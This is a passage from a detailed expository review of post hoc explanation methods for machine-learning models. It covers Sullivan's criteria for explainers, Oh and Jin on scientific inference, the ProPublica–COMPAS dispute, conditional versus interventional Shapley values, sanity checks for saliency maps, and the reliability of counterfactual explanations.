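3. **Ideals and rules.** What standard does that kind of idealization set, and does the method pass a test of it?
4. **Presentation.** Do the people who receive the explanation understand what it is for and where it stops being reliable?

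An explanation fails if it falls short at any stage, or if the stages don't fit together. For the second stage, Sullivan assumes that explainers practise minimalist idealization, an idea she takes from the philosopher Michael Strevens. A minimalist model keeps the factors that make a difference to the result and distorts only the others, as the gas law does. She offers three rules for testing whether an explainer's model does this. In the table, $b$ is the black box, $e$ is the explainer's model, and the last column applies each rule to the one-rule surrogate from the court example.

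| Rule | What it requires | The court's surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Map | $e(x)=b(x)$ for every input $x$ | Fails, since it matched only 90 of 100 cases |
| Elimination | Removing any features that $e$ treats as irrelevant leaves $b$'s decision unchanged | Holds for a 19-year-old with three priors, fails for a 30-year-old with two |
| Prob | One of the other rules holds with a probability above some threshold $t$ | Map passes if $t$ is 0.8 and fails if it is 0.95 |

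The Map rule does not test reasons, so a surrogate could pass it while using the wrong features. The Elimination rule does check the features, but somebody has to apply it to each decision separately. The Prob rule is easier to satisfy, and Sullivan thinks it may be good enough for an engineer looking for bugs. It suits a defendant less well, because she wants the actual reason for her score rather than the most probable one.

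LIME and SHAP do badly on these criteria. Sullivan cites a 2019 comparison by Lakkaraju and colleagues in which even the best method only approached 85% agreement with the black box, and LIME often scored lower. That level of agreement fails map and passes prob only if the threshold is low, and she doubts that even 80% is enough to establish what caused a decision. The figure is weak evidence about SHAP, whose values add up to the model's own prediction when the explanation includes every feature. On elimination, she cites models that researchers built for which LIME and SHAP hide the most important feature. This shows that the methods can break the rule, but not how often they do so with ordinary models.

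Sullivan knew of no experiment that tests elimination directly. The logical test of Anchor by Ignatiev and colleagues, described in the previous section, comes close to doing so. A model cannot run with an input missing, so "removing" a feature has to mean replacing its value. If it means trying every possible value, elimination requires the same guarantee as an abductive explanation.

Counterfactual explanations cannot be false, since they come from running the black box itself. Sullivan argues that they still don't escape the problem, because someone has to choose which of the many true counterfactuals to present, and the right choice depends on the purpose. Wachter and colleagues wanted counterfactuals to help people understand a decision, contest it, and find out how to get a different one. The last purpose, known as recourse, often conflicts with the first.

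Suppose race had the largest effect on a loan decision. A counterfactual meant to help the applicant understand the decision should include race. If it is meant for recourse, it has to leave race out, because she can't change her race, and suggest a change she can make, such as paying off a debt. That may be good advice, but if she thinks the debt is the reason she was refused, she will never learn about the discrimination.

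Recourse also depends on facts outside the model. If a model treats income and working hours as independent, an explanation of the model can do the same, but advice about raising one's income has to account for the real connection between them. Sullivan concludes that recourse needs a causal model of how the features affect one another. She cites a survey by Karimi and colleagues, which found that most recourse methods do not aim for one, and she counts these methods as failures. Another method by some of the same researchers, which uses probabilities because the available causal knowledge is incomplete, might succeed.

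Several studies of recourse methods measured whether users could predict the model's decisions, when they should have measured whether people could carry out the advice. Sullivan would accept a recourse statement that leaves out the main reason for a decision, provided the lender presents it as advice and makes clear that it does not explain the decision.

People who use the gas law have usually learned where it fails, but few defendants or patients know where SHAP fails. A method that passed every technical test could still mislead them, particularly if the model's owner picks the explanation people will find most agreeable.

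One of Sullivan's two proposals is to use several explainers together, as chemists use two incompatible models of the chemical bond because each captures something the other misses. This lowers the demands on each explainer and offers some protection against manipulation, since a technique designed to manipulate LIME's explanations did not work on SHAP. But nobody has a good rule for combining explanations that conflict, and seeing several at once may confuse people, so she thinks the approach may suit only engineers who audit models.

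The other option is to admit that explainers do something new. Scientific idealizations usually leave out particulars to reach a general pattern, while local explainers distort the general pattern to describe one case. Sullivan half-jokingly calls this "hasty generalization" and insists that its users would have to justify it before claiming success.

Her verdicts are provisional because they come from a qualitative review of other people's experiments and depend on her assumption that explainers should meet the minimalist standard. They are also compatible with Fleisher's conclusion, which was about what is possible in principle. His argument does show that we can't conclude an explanation gives no real understanding just because it is partly false.

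That does not show that a particular explanation is any good. For each method and each use, somebody has to show that the features the explanation leaves out make little difference to that model's predictions, find out for which inputs this is true, and make sure the reader knows. Physicists have done the equivalent for the gas law. A defendant's lawyer cannot start this work for a secret score like COMPAS, because she cannot run the model on altered records.

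### The diabetes study

Fleisher and Sullivan are mostly concerned with understanding the model. Oh defends explainers only as tools for science and proposes a standard called bounded factivity. In philosophy, factivity is the requirement that an explanation be true. A boundedly factive explanation is true within limits that its users openly acknowledge. Oh admits that this is not yet a usable criterion because it doesn't include a measure of how tight the limits should be.

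Oh also argues that Rudin's objection applies to interpretable models, since every one of them simplifies the world. People accept such a model if it is close enough to the world, so they should accept an explanation that is close enough to a black box. The analogy holds for a scientist who wants to learn about the world, since both interpretable models and post hoc explanations involve some error, but it fails for a defendant. A defendant can read the actual calculation in an interpretable model, while a post hoc explanation gives only an approximation of the black box's calculation.

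Oh relies on a study of type 2 diabetes to show that explainers can lead to discoveries. For *Explainable AI-based analysis of human pancreas sections*, Klein, Ziegler and colleagues (2026) collected microscope images of pancreas tissue from living donors. The images are too large and detailed for people to analyse unaided. Oh used the workshop version of the study, Klein (2024).

The team stained the tissue for six markers, including those for the different hormone-producing cells, fat cells and nerves. They trained networks to predict from the images whether a donor had diabetes, then used attention and feature attribution to see what the networks relied on. Researchers have usually concentrated on beta cells, which make insulin, but the best network relied more on alpha and delta cells, which also produce hormones, and on nerve tissue. The explanations also highlighted fat cells and scarring.

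The team then used these observations to choose features of the tissue to measure, such as the distance in micrometres between fat cells and islets, which are clusters of hormone-producing cells. They used a statistical model to test whether these measurements were associated with diabetes, adjusting for age, sex, body mass index and differences between donor groups and staining methods. Islets were significantly closer to fat cells in people with diabetes. Oh takes this to suggest that chemical signals from the fat cells affect the islets.

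The explanations gave the team a good idea, which it confirmed by other means. The association would hold even if the explanations had misdescribed the network, because the distance between a fat cell and an islet is a fact about the tissue. For the same reason, the result is not evidence that the explanations were faithful.

Oh acknowledges that a single study provides limited support. The study was also chosen because it went well, and judging explainers as a source of ideas requires knowing how many of their ideas fail. Oh does not say whether the statistical test used tissue from new donors. If it used the same images that suggested the idea, a chance pattern in them could have produced both the explanation and the association.

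### From the model to the world

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, have since set a stricter limit on what such studies can show. They argue that a reliable model and a faithful explanation of it do not together justify a claim about how the world works, however reliable the model and however faithful the explanation. Reliability is how well the model's predictions match what happens, and faithfulness is how well the explanation matches the model, but neither measures whether the model works the way the world does.

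They support this with three cases. In the first, from a 2021 study by DeGrave and colleagues, networks learned to detect a viral infection from chest X-rays. Saliency maps showed that the networks relied partly on the markers that label the left and right sides of the image. Swapping a marker between a positive and a negative image confirmed this, because it changed the output far more than swapping a random patch of the same size. The positive and negative images had come from different sources with different markers. This pattern did not hold at new hospitals, where the networks lost about half their performance.

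More testing exposed that error, but it would not expose the second. If sick patients lie differently on the table in every hospital that researchers can reach, a network that relies on posture will make the same predictions as one that detects disease, and testing in more of these hospitals will not distinguish them. A sick patient who lies like a healthy one would distinguish them, but to find or create such a case, researchers need to know something about posture and disease that neither the model nor the explanation can give them.

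In the third case the model is right about every possible input. It may still calculate its answers differently from the way nature produces the outcomes, just as the points and the two rules in the previous section gave identical predictions by different calculations. A scientist who infers how nature works from a faithful explanation of the model might be right, but she would have had the same evidence if she were wrong.

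One could build known causes into the model from the start, so that it has to share some of nature's structure. Oh and Jin reply that this knowledge then comes from the people who built it in, and that the model can still work differently from nature below the level they specified.

Explanations can still serve a weaker purpose, as a source of hypotheses that scientists then test against theory and experiment. The diabetes study fits this use, and Oh and Jin cite it among their examples of scientific work with explainers. TU Dresden (2026) went a little further in its summary of the study, writing that the disease involves interactions between cell types. The association between fat cells and diabetes is compatible with that claim, but also with diabetes changing where fat collects, or with a third factor behind both. Only further experiments could distinguish these possibilities.

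This argument also applies to interpretable models, although Oh and Jin address only opaque ones. The rule list that CORELS learned from Florida data is completely transparent in how it predicts arrests, but it does not show that being 19 causes anyone to be arrested. The difference between predicting arrests and explaining their causes does not matter to a defendant who asks only about the model, but it would matter to a legislature that took an explanation of her score, or the rule list itself, as evidence of why people reoffend.

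## Explanations that match the outputs but name the wrong reasons

Rudin thinks surrogates that match a model's outputs for the wrong reasons are a more important problem than surrogates that sometimes disagree with the model. Her main example is models that predict rearrest, most of which use age and criminal history but not race. Race is correlated with both in her datasets, so a surrogate could reproduce most of such a model's predictions with the rule "This person is predicted to be arrested because they are black." A judge who read this would wrongly conclude that the model had used the defendant's race.

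Rudin believes that ProPublica, an American news organisation, made this mistake in 2016 when it investigated COMPAS. ProPublica did fit a model to COMPAS scores, and the model included race. But it also compared the scores directly with later arrests, and an error in the fitted model would not affect that comparison.

### ProPublica's model of the scores

Northpointe, now called Equivant, sells COMPAS. The company collects 137 answers about each person from a questionnaire and criminal records, and uses some of them to calculate a recidivism score from 1 to 10. Scores of 1 to 4 are low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. ProPublica reported that none of the questions is about race and that the company would not disclose its exact calculations.

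ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method. The reporters obtained the COMPAS scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and matched them to court records by name and date of birth. They then fitted a logistic regression to data on 6,172 defendants, using race, sex, age, number of earlier offences, seriousness of the charge and whether the person was arrested again within two years to predict whether the score was medium or high.

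The coefficient for black defendants was 0.477, which multiplies the odds of a medium or high score by about 1.6. ProPublica reported this as black defendants being 45% more likely to get a higher score. That figure is right for the regression's baseline defendant, a white man aged 25 to 45 with no earlier offences and no later arrest, who faces a felony charge. The regression predicts an 18% chance of a medium or high score for him and a 26% chance for an otherwise identical black man. If both men had ten earlier offences, the chances would be 76% and 84%, so the black man would be only 10% more likely to get a higher score.

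ProPublica wrote in its main article that this test "isolated the effect of race" from the other factors. Readers could easily take that to mean that the formula itself responds to race, which the regression cannot establish. The regression did not include education or employment, which COMPAS uses, and it did include later arrests, which had not happened when COMPAS produced its scores. It does show that among defendants who were similar on the factors it included, black defendants more often got a medium or high score.

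### The unequal error rates

ProPublica's other finding came from counting. For 7,214 defendants, the reporters compared the scores with what happened over the next two years.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of those with no new arrest who had scored medium or high | 45% | 23% |
| Share of those with a new arrest who had scored low | 28% | 48% |
| Share of those scoring medium or high who had a new arrest | 63% | 59% |

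These percentages would be the same whatever formula had produced the scores, so Rudin's complaint about surrogates does not apply to them. People can still disagree about whether they show unfairness. A medium or high score was about equally reliable for both groups, as the last row shows, but the groups had different rearrest rates (51% and 39%). Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, notes that a calibrated score, which means the same risk for each group, usually cannot also have equal false positive rates, and he argues against using equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. The rearrest rates need some caution because Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found an important error in how ProPublica built its two-year datasets.

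### The criminologists' rejoinder

Rudin writes that unfaithfulness is possibly the main flaw that criminologists identified in ProPublica's analysis. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (2016), the rejoinder she cites by Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, mostly makes other complaints. They object that ProPublica studied people awaiting trial, whereas Northpointe developed the scale for people under supervision after their cases had ended. They also object that ProPublica merged three risk categories into two, ignored the established standards for testing bias, and treated higher average scores as a sign of bias. Their closest point to Rudin's objection is that ProPublica predicted a score from arrests that came after it, which they thought confused the independent and dependent variables.

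Flores and colleagues asked instead whether a given score meant the same risk for both groups. A randomly chosen person with a new arrest had a higher score than a randomly chosen person without one 69% of the time among white defendants and 70% of the time among black defendants. Knowing a person's race as well as their score did not significantly improve the prediction of a new arrest. They concluded that there was no evidence of racial bias. Equivant took the same position in its *Response to ProPublica*, describing its scales as equally accurate for black and white defendants.

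However, the rejoinder's own tables reproduce the gap in false positives, with rates of 42% for black defendants and 22% for white defendants. When Flores and colleagues counted only high scores as predictions of arrest, the rates fell to 14% and 5%, a larger gap in relative terms. They and ProPublica roughly agree on the counts but disagree about what would make a score biased.

### Reconstructing COMPAS from the outside

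Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) state the objection about wrong reasons most fully in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, where they try to work out what COMPAS computes. Northpointe's guide for practitioners gives the score for violent recidivism as a weighted sum of a person's age, age at first arrest, and three subscales (history of violence, education and work, and noncompliance). Under that formula, the lowest score at each age should belong to someone who was first arrested at that age and has nothing else that raises the score. These lowest scores should lie on a straight line when plotted against age. In the Broward data, they lie on a curve that falls steeply for young people and flattens later, and the general recidivism score has a similar curve.

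Rudin and colleagues estimated each curve from about 100 people and subtracted it from everyone's score. They then trained four types of model to predict the remainder, with and without race as an input. For the general score, the linear model had a typical error of 0.572 without race and 0.562 with it, and the other three types improved by similar amounts. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are taken into account.

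A repeat of ProPublica's regression on slightly different data again gave a large coefficient for race. So one model of COMPAS can rely on race, and another that doesn't use race can be almost as accurate. Their accuracy doesn't show which of them resembles COMPAS.

Rudin, Wang and Coker changed their explanation of ProPublica's mistake between versions of their paper. In 2018, they wrote that ProPublica had assumed a linear effect of age, but its regression sorted people into three age bands. In the version published in 2020, they say only that ProPublica's assumptions about age disagree with the data. The objection still has force, because they estimate that the age component of the general score falls by about 0.8 points on the raw scale between 25 and 45, and ProPublica's regression treats everyone in that range as the same age. If the black defendants in that band were younger on average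 than the white ones, the coefficient for race would include part of the effect of age.

The reconstruction has its own weaknesses. Rudin and colleagues lacked all 12 items on education and work and all 10 on substance abuse, and they could not predict the remainder well from the data they had. They thought the missing items, including one about how hard the person finds it to get a job above minimum wage, were probably correlated with race. Adding race slightly reduced the error in all eight of their comparisons. The reconstruction is also an outside model of a black box, and they admit that only COMPAS's designers could verify it. Their claim that COMPAS "does not necessarily depend on race" is well supported, but the data do not show that COMPAS does not use race or proxies for race.

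### The company's reply

Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza replied for Northpointe in 2020. They called the formula in the guide an "informal description" for practitioners, who they said did not need to know how the model transforms its variables. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) quote and answer their main points in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*. They objected that this "description" was an equation, and took the reply to mean that COMPAS probably does transform age, as they had conjectured.

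Some of the company's other points were better. Rudin and colleagues had tested whether age still mattered after the subtraction, but their models "without age" included age at first arrest, which is closely related to age. They replied that they had found no separate effect of that variable. They had also counted charges, while COMPAS counts arrests. When they redid the analysis with arrests, the link between the score and criminal history became somewhat clearer.

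Equivant had already objected to claims that the risk score uses all 137 answers. Its 2018 *Official Response to Science Advances* explained that most of them measure a person's needs and do not enter the score. Rudin and colleagues accepted that the violence score uses at most 26 answers. Equivant's *Continuing the Conversation On Bias* states that the assessment does not include race, as ProPublica also reported.

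Nobody in this dispute has shown that COMPAS takes race as an input. It does use answers about work and education, which can make the scores differ by race.

### How an unused feature gets the credit

An explanation of a black box can include a feature that the black box doesn't use. For example, suppose the black box is $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$, so its output depends only on the first feature. Both features follow a standard normal distribution, and their correlation is 0.8.

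An analyst who has only $x_2$ would fit the surrogate $0.8x_2$, which accounts for 64% of the variation in the model's outputs while using entirely the wrong feature. An analyst who has both features would recover $x_1$ exactly and give $x_2$ a weight of zero. Now suppose the analyst has $x_2$ but only a blurred version of $x_1$, with random noise of standard deviation 0.6 added. If $z$ is the blurred version, the best linear surrogate is

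$$0.5z+0.4x_2$$

The explanation accounts for 82% of the variation, and a reader would think that $x_2$ mattered nearly as much as the other feature. ProPublica was in a similar position. Its analysis grouped age into three broad bands and included nothing on education or work.

Feature attributions can make the same mistake even when the analyst has every feature in full. To calculate the expected predictions that go into a Shapley value, the analyst has to fill in the features that are not yet known. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, compare two ways of doing so, where $S$ is the set of known features:

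$$v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S]\qquad v_{\text{int}}(S)=\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)]$$

Conditional Shapley values, which Chen and colleagues call observational, draw the unknown features from people who share the known ones. Interventional Shapley values set the known features to their given values and draw the unknown ones from the whole population, as if the two groups of features were unrelated. For a person with $x_1=1$ and $x_2=1$, the expected predictions are:

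| Features known | Conditional | Interventional |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ only | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ only | 0.8 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The methods differ only where $x_2$ alone is known. Among people with $x_2=1$, the average of $x_1$ is 0.8, because the correlation is 0.8 and both features have the same spread. In the whole population, it is 0. Either feature can come first, so each Shapley value is the average of two changes. The conditional values are

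$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\bigl[(1-0)+(1-0.8)\bigr]=0.6\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12\bigl[(0.8-0)+(1-1)\bigr]=0.4$$

and the interventional values are

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\bigl[(1-0)+(1-0)\bigr]=1\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12\bigl[(0-0)+(1-1)\bigr]=0$$

Both pairs sum to 1, so both satisfy local accuracy. But the conditional values give 40% of the credit to a feature that the model never uses. With a correlation of $\rho$, this share is $\rho/2$, so it reaches half when the features are perfectly correlated.

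Chen and colleagues found the same effect in real data. They trained a linear model on a national health survey of 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. They then calculated the importance of body mass index, which the model did not use. It had an interventional value of zero but a nonzero conditional value, and including it reduced the conditional values of the other features. Conditional values therefore depend on which features someone lists. A lender could make income look less important by listing several features correlated with it, without changing the model.

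### Methods that change the model's own inputs

Rudin's complaint therefore applies to surrogates that can use different features from the original model and to conditional attributions, but not to every post hoc method. If an explainer changes $x_2$ while holding $x_1$ fixed, the output stays the same. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) cites a proof that interventional values never credit a feature that does not affect the output when the others are held fixed. It also reports that some researchers see it as a strength when conditional values do credit such a feature. LIME would also give $x_2$ no weight in this example if it varied the two features independently, and a minimal counterfactual could not include a change to $x_2$.

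However, these methods run the model on unrealistic data. To find the interventional expectation for $x_2=1$, the analyst combines that value with every value of $x_1$ in the population, including −1.5. Among people with $x_2=1$, $x_1$ has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.6, so −1.5 is almost four standard deviations below the mean. This is harmless for $f=x_1$, which follows the same formula everywhere, but a flexible model may give strange outputs where it had no training data.

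Suppose the model also adds 10 whenever $x_2$ exceeds $x_1$ by more than 2.5, which affects about four people in 100,000. The interventional calculation pairs $x_2=1$ with values of $x_1$ below −1.5 about 7% of the time, which raises the expected prediction for $x_2$ alone from 0 to 0.67. The interventional values become roughly 0.67 for $x_1$ and 0.33 for $x_2$, while the conditional values stay at about 0.6 and 0.4. The interventional explanation is true of the model, which now uses $x_2$, but it gives $x_2$ a third of the credit because of how the model treats combinations of values that almost no one has.

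Conditional values mostly avoid such people, but the analyst has to estimate how all the features depend on one another, which is difficult when there are many. Even for linear models, Chen and colleagues had to assume the data were normally distributed, and the exact calculation still grew exponentially with the number of features.

### True to the model or true to the data

Chen and colleagues think the choice between interventional and conditional Shapley values depends on the purpose, whereas earlier researchers had mostly argued that one kind was right in general. Interventional values are "true to the model" because they credit only features the model uses, while conditional values are "true to the data" because they share credit among features that carry the same information.

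They support this with two experiments. In the first, they trained a logistic regression on data from LendingClub, an online lender, to predict which borrowers would default. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, then set the top features to their average values one at a time, up to ten. The predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the interventional ranking. This result is close to guaranteed, however. In a linear model, the interventional value of a feature is

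$$\phi_i=\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$$

where $\beta_i$ is its weight and $\mu_i$ its average. That is exactly how much the output changes when someone sets the feature to its average. The experiment illustrates what interventional values measure, but it is weak evidence that real applicants would benefit from them, since people can rarely change one part of their finances and leave the rest alone.

In the other experiment, which concerned discovery, Chen and colleagues took gene activity measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They then fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to pick one feature from a correlated group and drop the others. Ranking the genes by conditional values found more of the 40 true genes than ranking them by interventional values. This helps a biologist choosing genes to test, because the lasso may have dropped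 a gene that matters and picked a correlated one. Switching to an elastic net, which spreads weight across correlated features, also helped, because even its interventional values reflected the correlations.

Chen and colleagues prefer interventional values for most explanations of models, but they also describe using conditional values to detect bias. A linear model that excludes a sensitive feature can still depend on it through correlated features. A conditional value for the excluded feature can reveal this, though so can simpler checks for correlation. For a score like COMPAS, race could have an interventional value of zero and a conditional value well above zero. Both would be correct, but a reader would be misled if they took the first to mean that scores are unrelated to race, or the second to mean that the model uses race as an input.

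*Rational Shapley Values* (2021) later distinguished interventions on the model's inputs from interventions in the world, which require the kind of causal knowledge that Sullivan demands for recourse. The paper also defends using unrealistic inputs for some purposes. Someone tracing where a model's decision changes may not care if an input describes a teenage grandmother, and a regulator may want to know how a deployed model would treat even impossible cases.

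*Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) proposes splitting the Shapley value into a part for the model and a part for the dependencies between features. In the original example, comparing the two kinds of value could split the 0.4 for $x_2$ into 0 from the model and 0.4 from the correlation. A reader who saw both parts would know that the model ignores $x_2$ but that $x_2$ still helps predict its output.

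Researchers disagree about which of the two to use. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) says the choice is often the most consequential one in a Shapley analysis. It reports that one group recommends interventional values for almost all uses, while another rejects them for risk management because they can give correlated features implausibly large values. It also describes a compromise that calculates interventional values using only realistic combinations of features. This would remove the distortion from the four people in 100,000, but someone has to decide which combinations are realistic. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* calls the choice controversial and runs its own fairness audit on US census data both ways.

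Secrecy limits which kind of value an analyst can compute. An analyst can estimate conditional values from a table of past scores and the features of the people who received them, which is roughly what ProPublica obtained from Broward County. Interventional values require running the model on altered records, and neither ProPublica nor Rudin and colleagues could do that with COMPAS. Jackson and Mendoza reply that every agency using the company's instruments already has full access to the variables and the scoring process. The agencies could therefore test directly whether changing an answer changes a score.

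## What tests and theorems show about explanation methods

For a model as simple as $f=x_1$, anyone can check whether an explanation identifies the right feature by looking at the formula. An image network with millions of weights is too complex to check this way, so researchers evaluate explanation methods indirectly. Some train networks in a way that lets them know which features the networks use, some randomize a network's weights and check whether its explanations change, and some prove theorems about what a given type of method can achieve.

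Rudin begins with two saliency maps for the same photograph, one for the class "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", which look almost identical. She expects this to happen often, because saliency maps tend to highlight edges, and a photograph has the same edges whichever class the map is for. She also complains that researchers usually show only the map for the correct class, which could look just as good if the network were always wrong. A reader who sees a dog's outline highlighted under the label "husky" will think the network recognised the dog, but would not think so after seeing the flute map.

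However, two identical maps can both be correct. Suppose that brightening a pixel by one unit adds 2 to the husky score and subtracts 2 from the flute score. Saliency maps drop the sign, so both show a 2 at that pixel, which is how sensitive each score is. The husky example is therefore better evidence for Rudin's complaint that explanations leave out too much than for her claim that they must be wrong, and it is only one photograph. It would be much more damaging if a map looked the same whatever the network had learned, which researchers can test.

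### Scrambling the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested saliency maps in two ways. In one, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working down until nothing learned was left. At each stage they made a new map and compared it with the original. A scrambled network can't recognise anything, so a map that depends on what the network learned should change.

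In the other test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network does no better than chance on new images. They then compared this network's maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

The tests used a large network trained on labelled photographs from ImageNet, and small networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. The table gives the results for random weights.

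| Method | How it makes the map | Effect of random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Takes the derivative of the class score for each pixel | Map changes |
| GradCAM | Weights the patterns in the last convolutional layer by their effect on the score | Map changes |
| Guided backpropagation | Takes the gradient but drops negative values on the way back through the network | No change |
| Guided GradCAM | Multiplies the previous two | No change |
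| Gradient × input | Multiplies the gradient by the pixel's value | Outline stays, signs are scrambled |
| Integrated gradients | Adds up gradients on the way from a blank image to the real one | Outline stays, signs are scrambled |

The maps from the last two methods were the most visually misleading. The shape of a bird was still visible after several blocks of the network had been randomized, although the signed values had lost their correlation with the original map almost immediately. With handwritten digits, this happens because background pixels have the value zero. Multiplying them by any gradient gives zero, so the digit stands out even if the gradient is random.

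Adebayo and colleagues also showed that a single layer of random filters produces maps that mark edges, because pixels at an edge activate the filters in a different pattern from pixels in a uniform area. An edge detector, which uses no trained model, produced images strikingly similar to some saliency maps. People therefore can't judge a saliency map by whether it highlights sensible parts of the image.

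### Corrections to the scrambling test

The finding against guided backpropagation now looks weaker. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the finding may reflect the images used in the test rather than the method. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a correct map for the trained network will highlight the digit, and a map for a random network may well do the same.

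Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which the maps for a trained and an untrained network ought to differ. In one, they placed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of the two determined the label. With both guided backpropagation and the plain gradient, maps for the untrained network highlighted both photographs, while maps for the trained network highlighted only the relevant one. They accept that an explanation must depend on the model, but they think the test may be too weak to show which of two methods is better.

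Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a problem with the scoring. The test often measures the likeness of two maps $A$ and $B$ by structural similarity, which includes the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C}$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the two maps within a patch, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C$ is a small constant. If both variances are 1 and $C$ is 0.01, two identical maps score 1. Two maps of pure random noise have a covariance of zero and score about 0.005. Since a low score counts as a pass, a method that ignored the network and printed noise would pass easily. Gradient maps are noisy, which helps to explain why they did so well.

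Binder and colleagues also object to expecting maps to change completely when a network's upper layers are scrambled. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, scrambling the upper layers can't make the network respond to it, so the lake will be dark in a correct map both before and after. When they covered up the regions that each map ranked highest and measured the effect on the prediction, guided backpropagation did substantially better than the gradient or integrated gradients. They also cite later work in which integrated gradients passed the scrambling test when the maps kept the distinction between positive and negative values.

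The experiments show that on ordinary images, guided backpropagation's map can look the same for a trained and an untrained network, though they do not establish that the method is useless. A reader cannot learn anything from such a map about what the network learned, even if the map is correct.

### Shortcuts planted in the training data

People often want explanations to check whether a model relies on a spurious signal, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection with it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations reveal such signals. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. The models were trained to judge bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays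 or identify dog breeds.

They then checked that the networks relied on the signal. A network passed if adding the signal to images of other classes made it switch to the planted class more than 85% of the time. Their normal networks switched less than 10% of the time. For a network that relies on the tag, a perfect map of a tagged image marks only the tag, so they scored the real maps by their structural similarity to this ideal. They treated scores of 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate similarity and scores above 0.75 as high.

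In each cell below, the first score is for a network that relied on the tag, and the second is for a normal network given the same tagged images.

| Method | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
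| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

The maps highlight the tag when the network relies on it, and guided backpropagation does this best. But they also highlight the tag when the network does not use it. For dog breeds, the gradient map marked the tag slightly more clearly for the network that did not use it. An engineer who saw only that map could not tell whether her network used the tag. The blurred background was even harder to detect, and no method did so reliably.

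Adebayo and colleagues were most interested in engineers who don't know what signal to look for and see only images without it. To simulate this, they compared the two kinds of network's maps of untagged images. On the hand X-rays, the similarity was 0.75 for guided backpropagation and between 0.35 and 0.39 for the other three methods. They conclude that no method would alert the engineer. But on their scale, scores below 0.4 mean weak similarity, so the maps from those three methods did differ. The conclusion still seems right in practice, because an engineer normally has one network and nothing to compare it with, and a map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image.

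A method called TCAV gave fewer false alarms. The user supplies examples of a concept, such as images with the tag, and TCAV measures how much the prediction depends on that concept. It detected the tag and the stripes but missed the blur, and it works only for concepts the user thinks to test. When Adebayo and colleagues gave explanations to people who had not been told about the signals, none of the methods led them to reject the faulty models conclusively.

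Not everyone accepts this negative result. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to measure how well explainers detect unknown signals, and its subtitle says some may be effective. The 2022 experiments behind that result also covered only images, whereas Ribeiro and colleagues' list of words made the newsgroup classifier's shortcut obvious. Saliency maps revealed the left-and-right markers in the chest X-rays, but the researchers swapped the markers to confirm the finding, and the table shows why this check matters.

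### Counterfactuals with nothing behind them

A counterfactual explanation comes from running the model itself, so these false alarms can't affect it. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) raise a different worry in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*. A classifier has to give an answer for every input, even in regions where it had no training data, and it may have small pockets in which its answer is an accident of training. A search for the smallest change that flips the decision can end up in one of these pockets.

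They call a counterfactual justified if a continuous path connects it to a correctly classified training case without the prediction changing. To look for unjustified ones, they took a case and found the nearest correctly classified training case with the other label. They then sampled many points within that distance of the original case and grouped neighbouring points to which the model gave the other label. If a group could not be linked to any correctly classified training case, its points were unjustified.

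They also ran three methods of generating counterfactuals on the riskiest cases, where at least a quarter of the possible counterfactuals nearby were unjustified.

| Data and model | Cases with any unjustified counterfactuals nearby | Generated counterfactuals that were justified, in risky cases |
|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers, random forest | 41% | 63–70% |
| Half-moons (artificial), random forest | 37% | 67–83% |
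| Boston housing, random forest | 63% | 84–100% |
| Boston housing, support vector classifier | 29% | 93–100% |
| ProPublica's recidivism data, random forest | 81% | 94–98% |

The recidivism figures are the most relevant to Rudin's argument. Unjustified counterfactuals existed close to the data points of 81% of the people, but even in the risky cases the methods produced one at most 6% of the time. The problem also depends on the model. Logistic regression never has pockets of unjustified counterfactuals, and on the housing data the support vector classifier had far fewer than the random forest.

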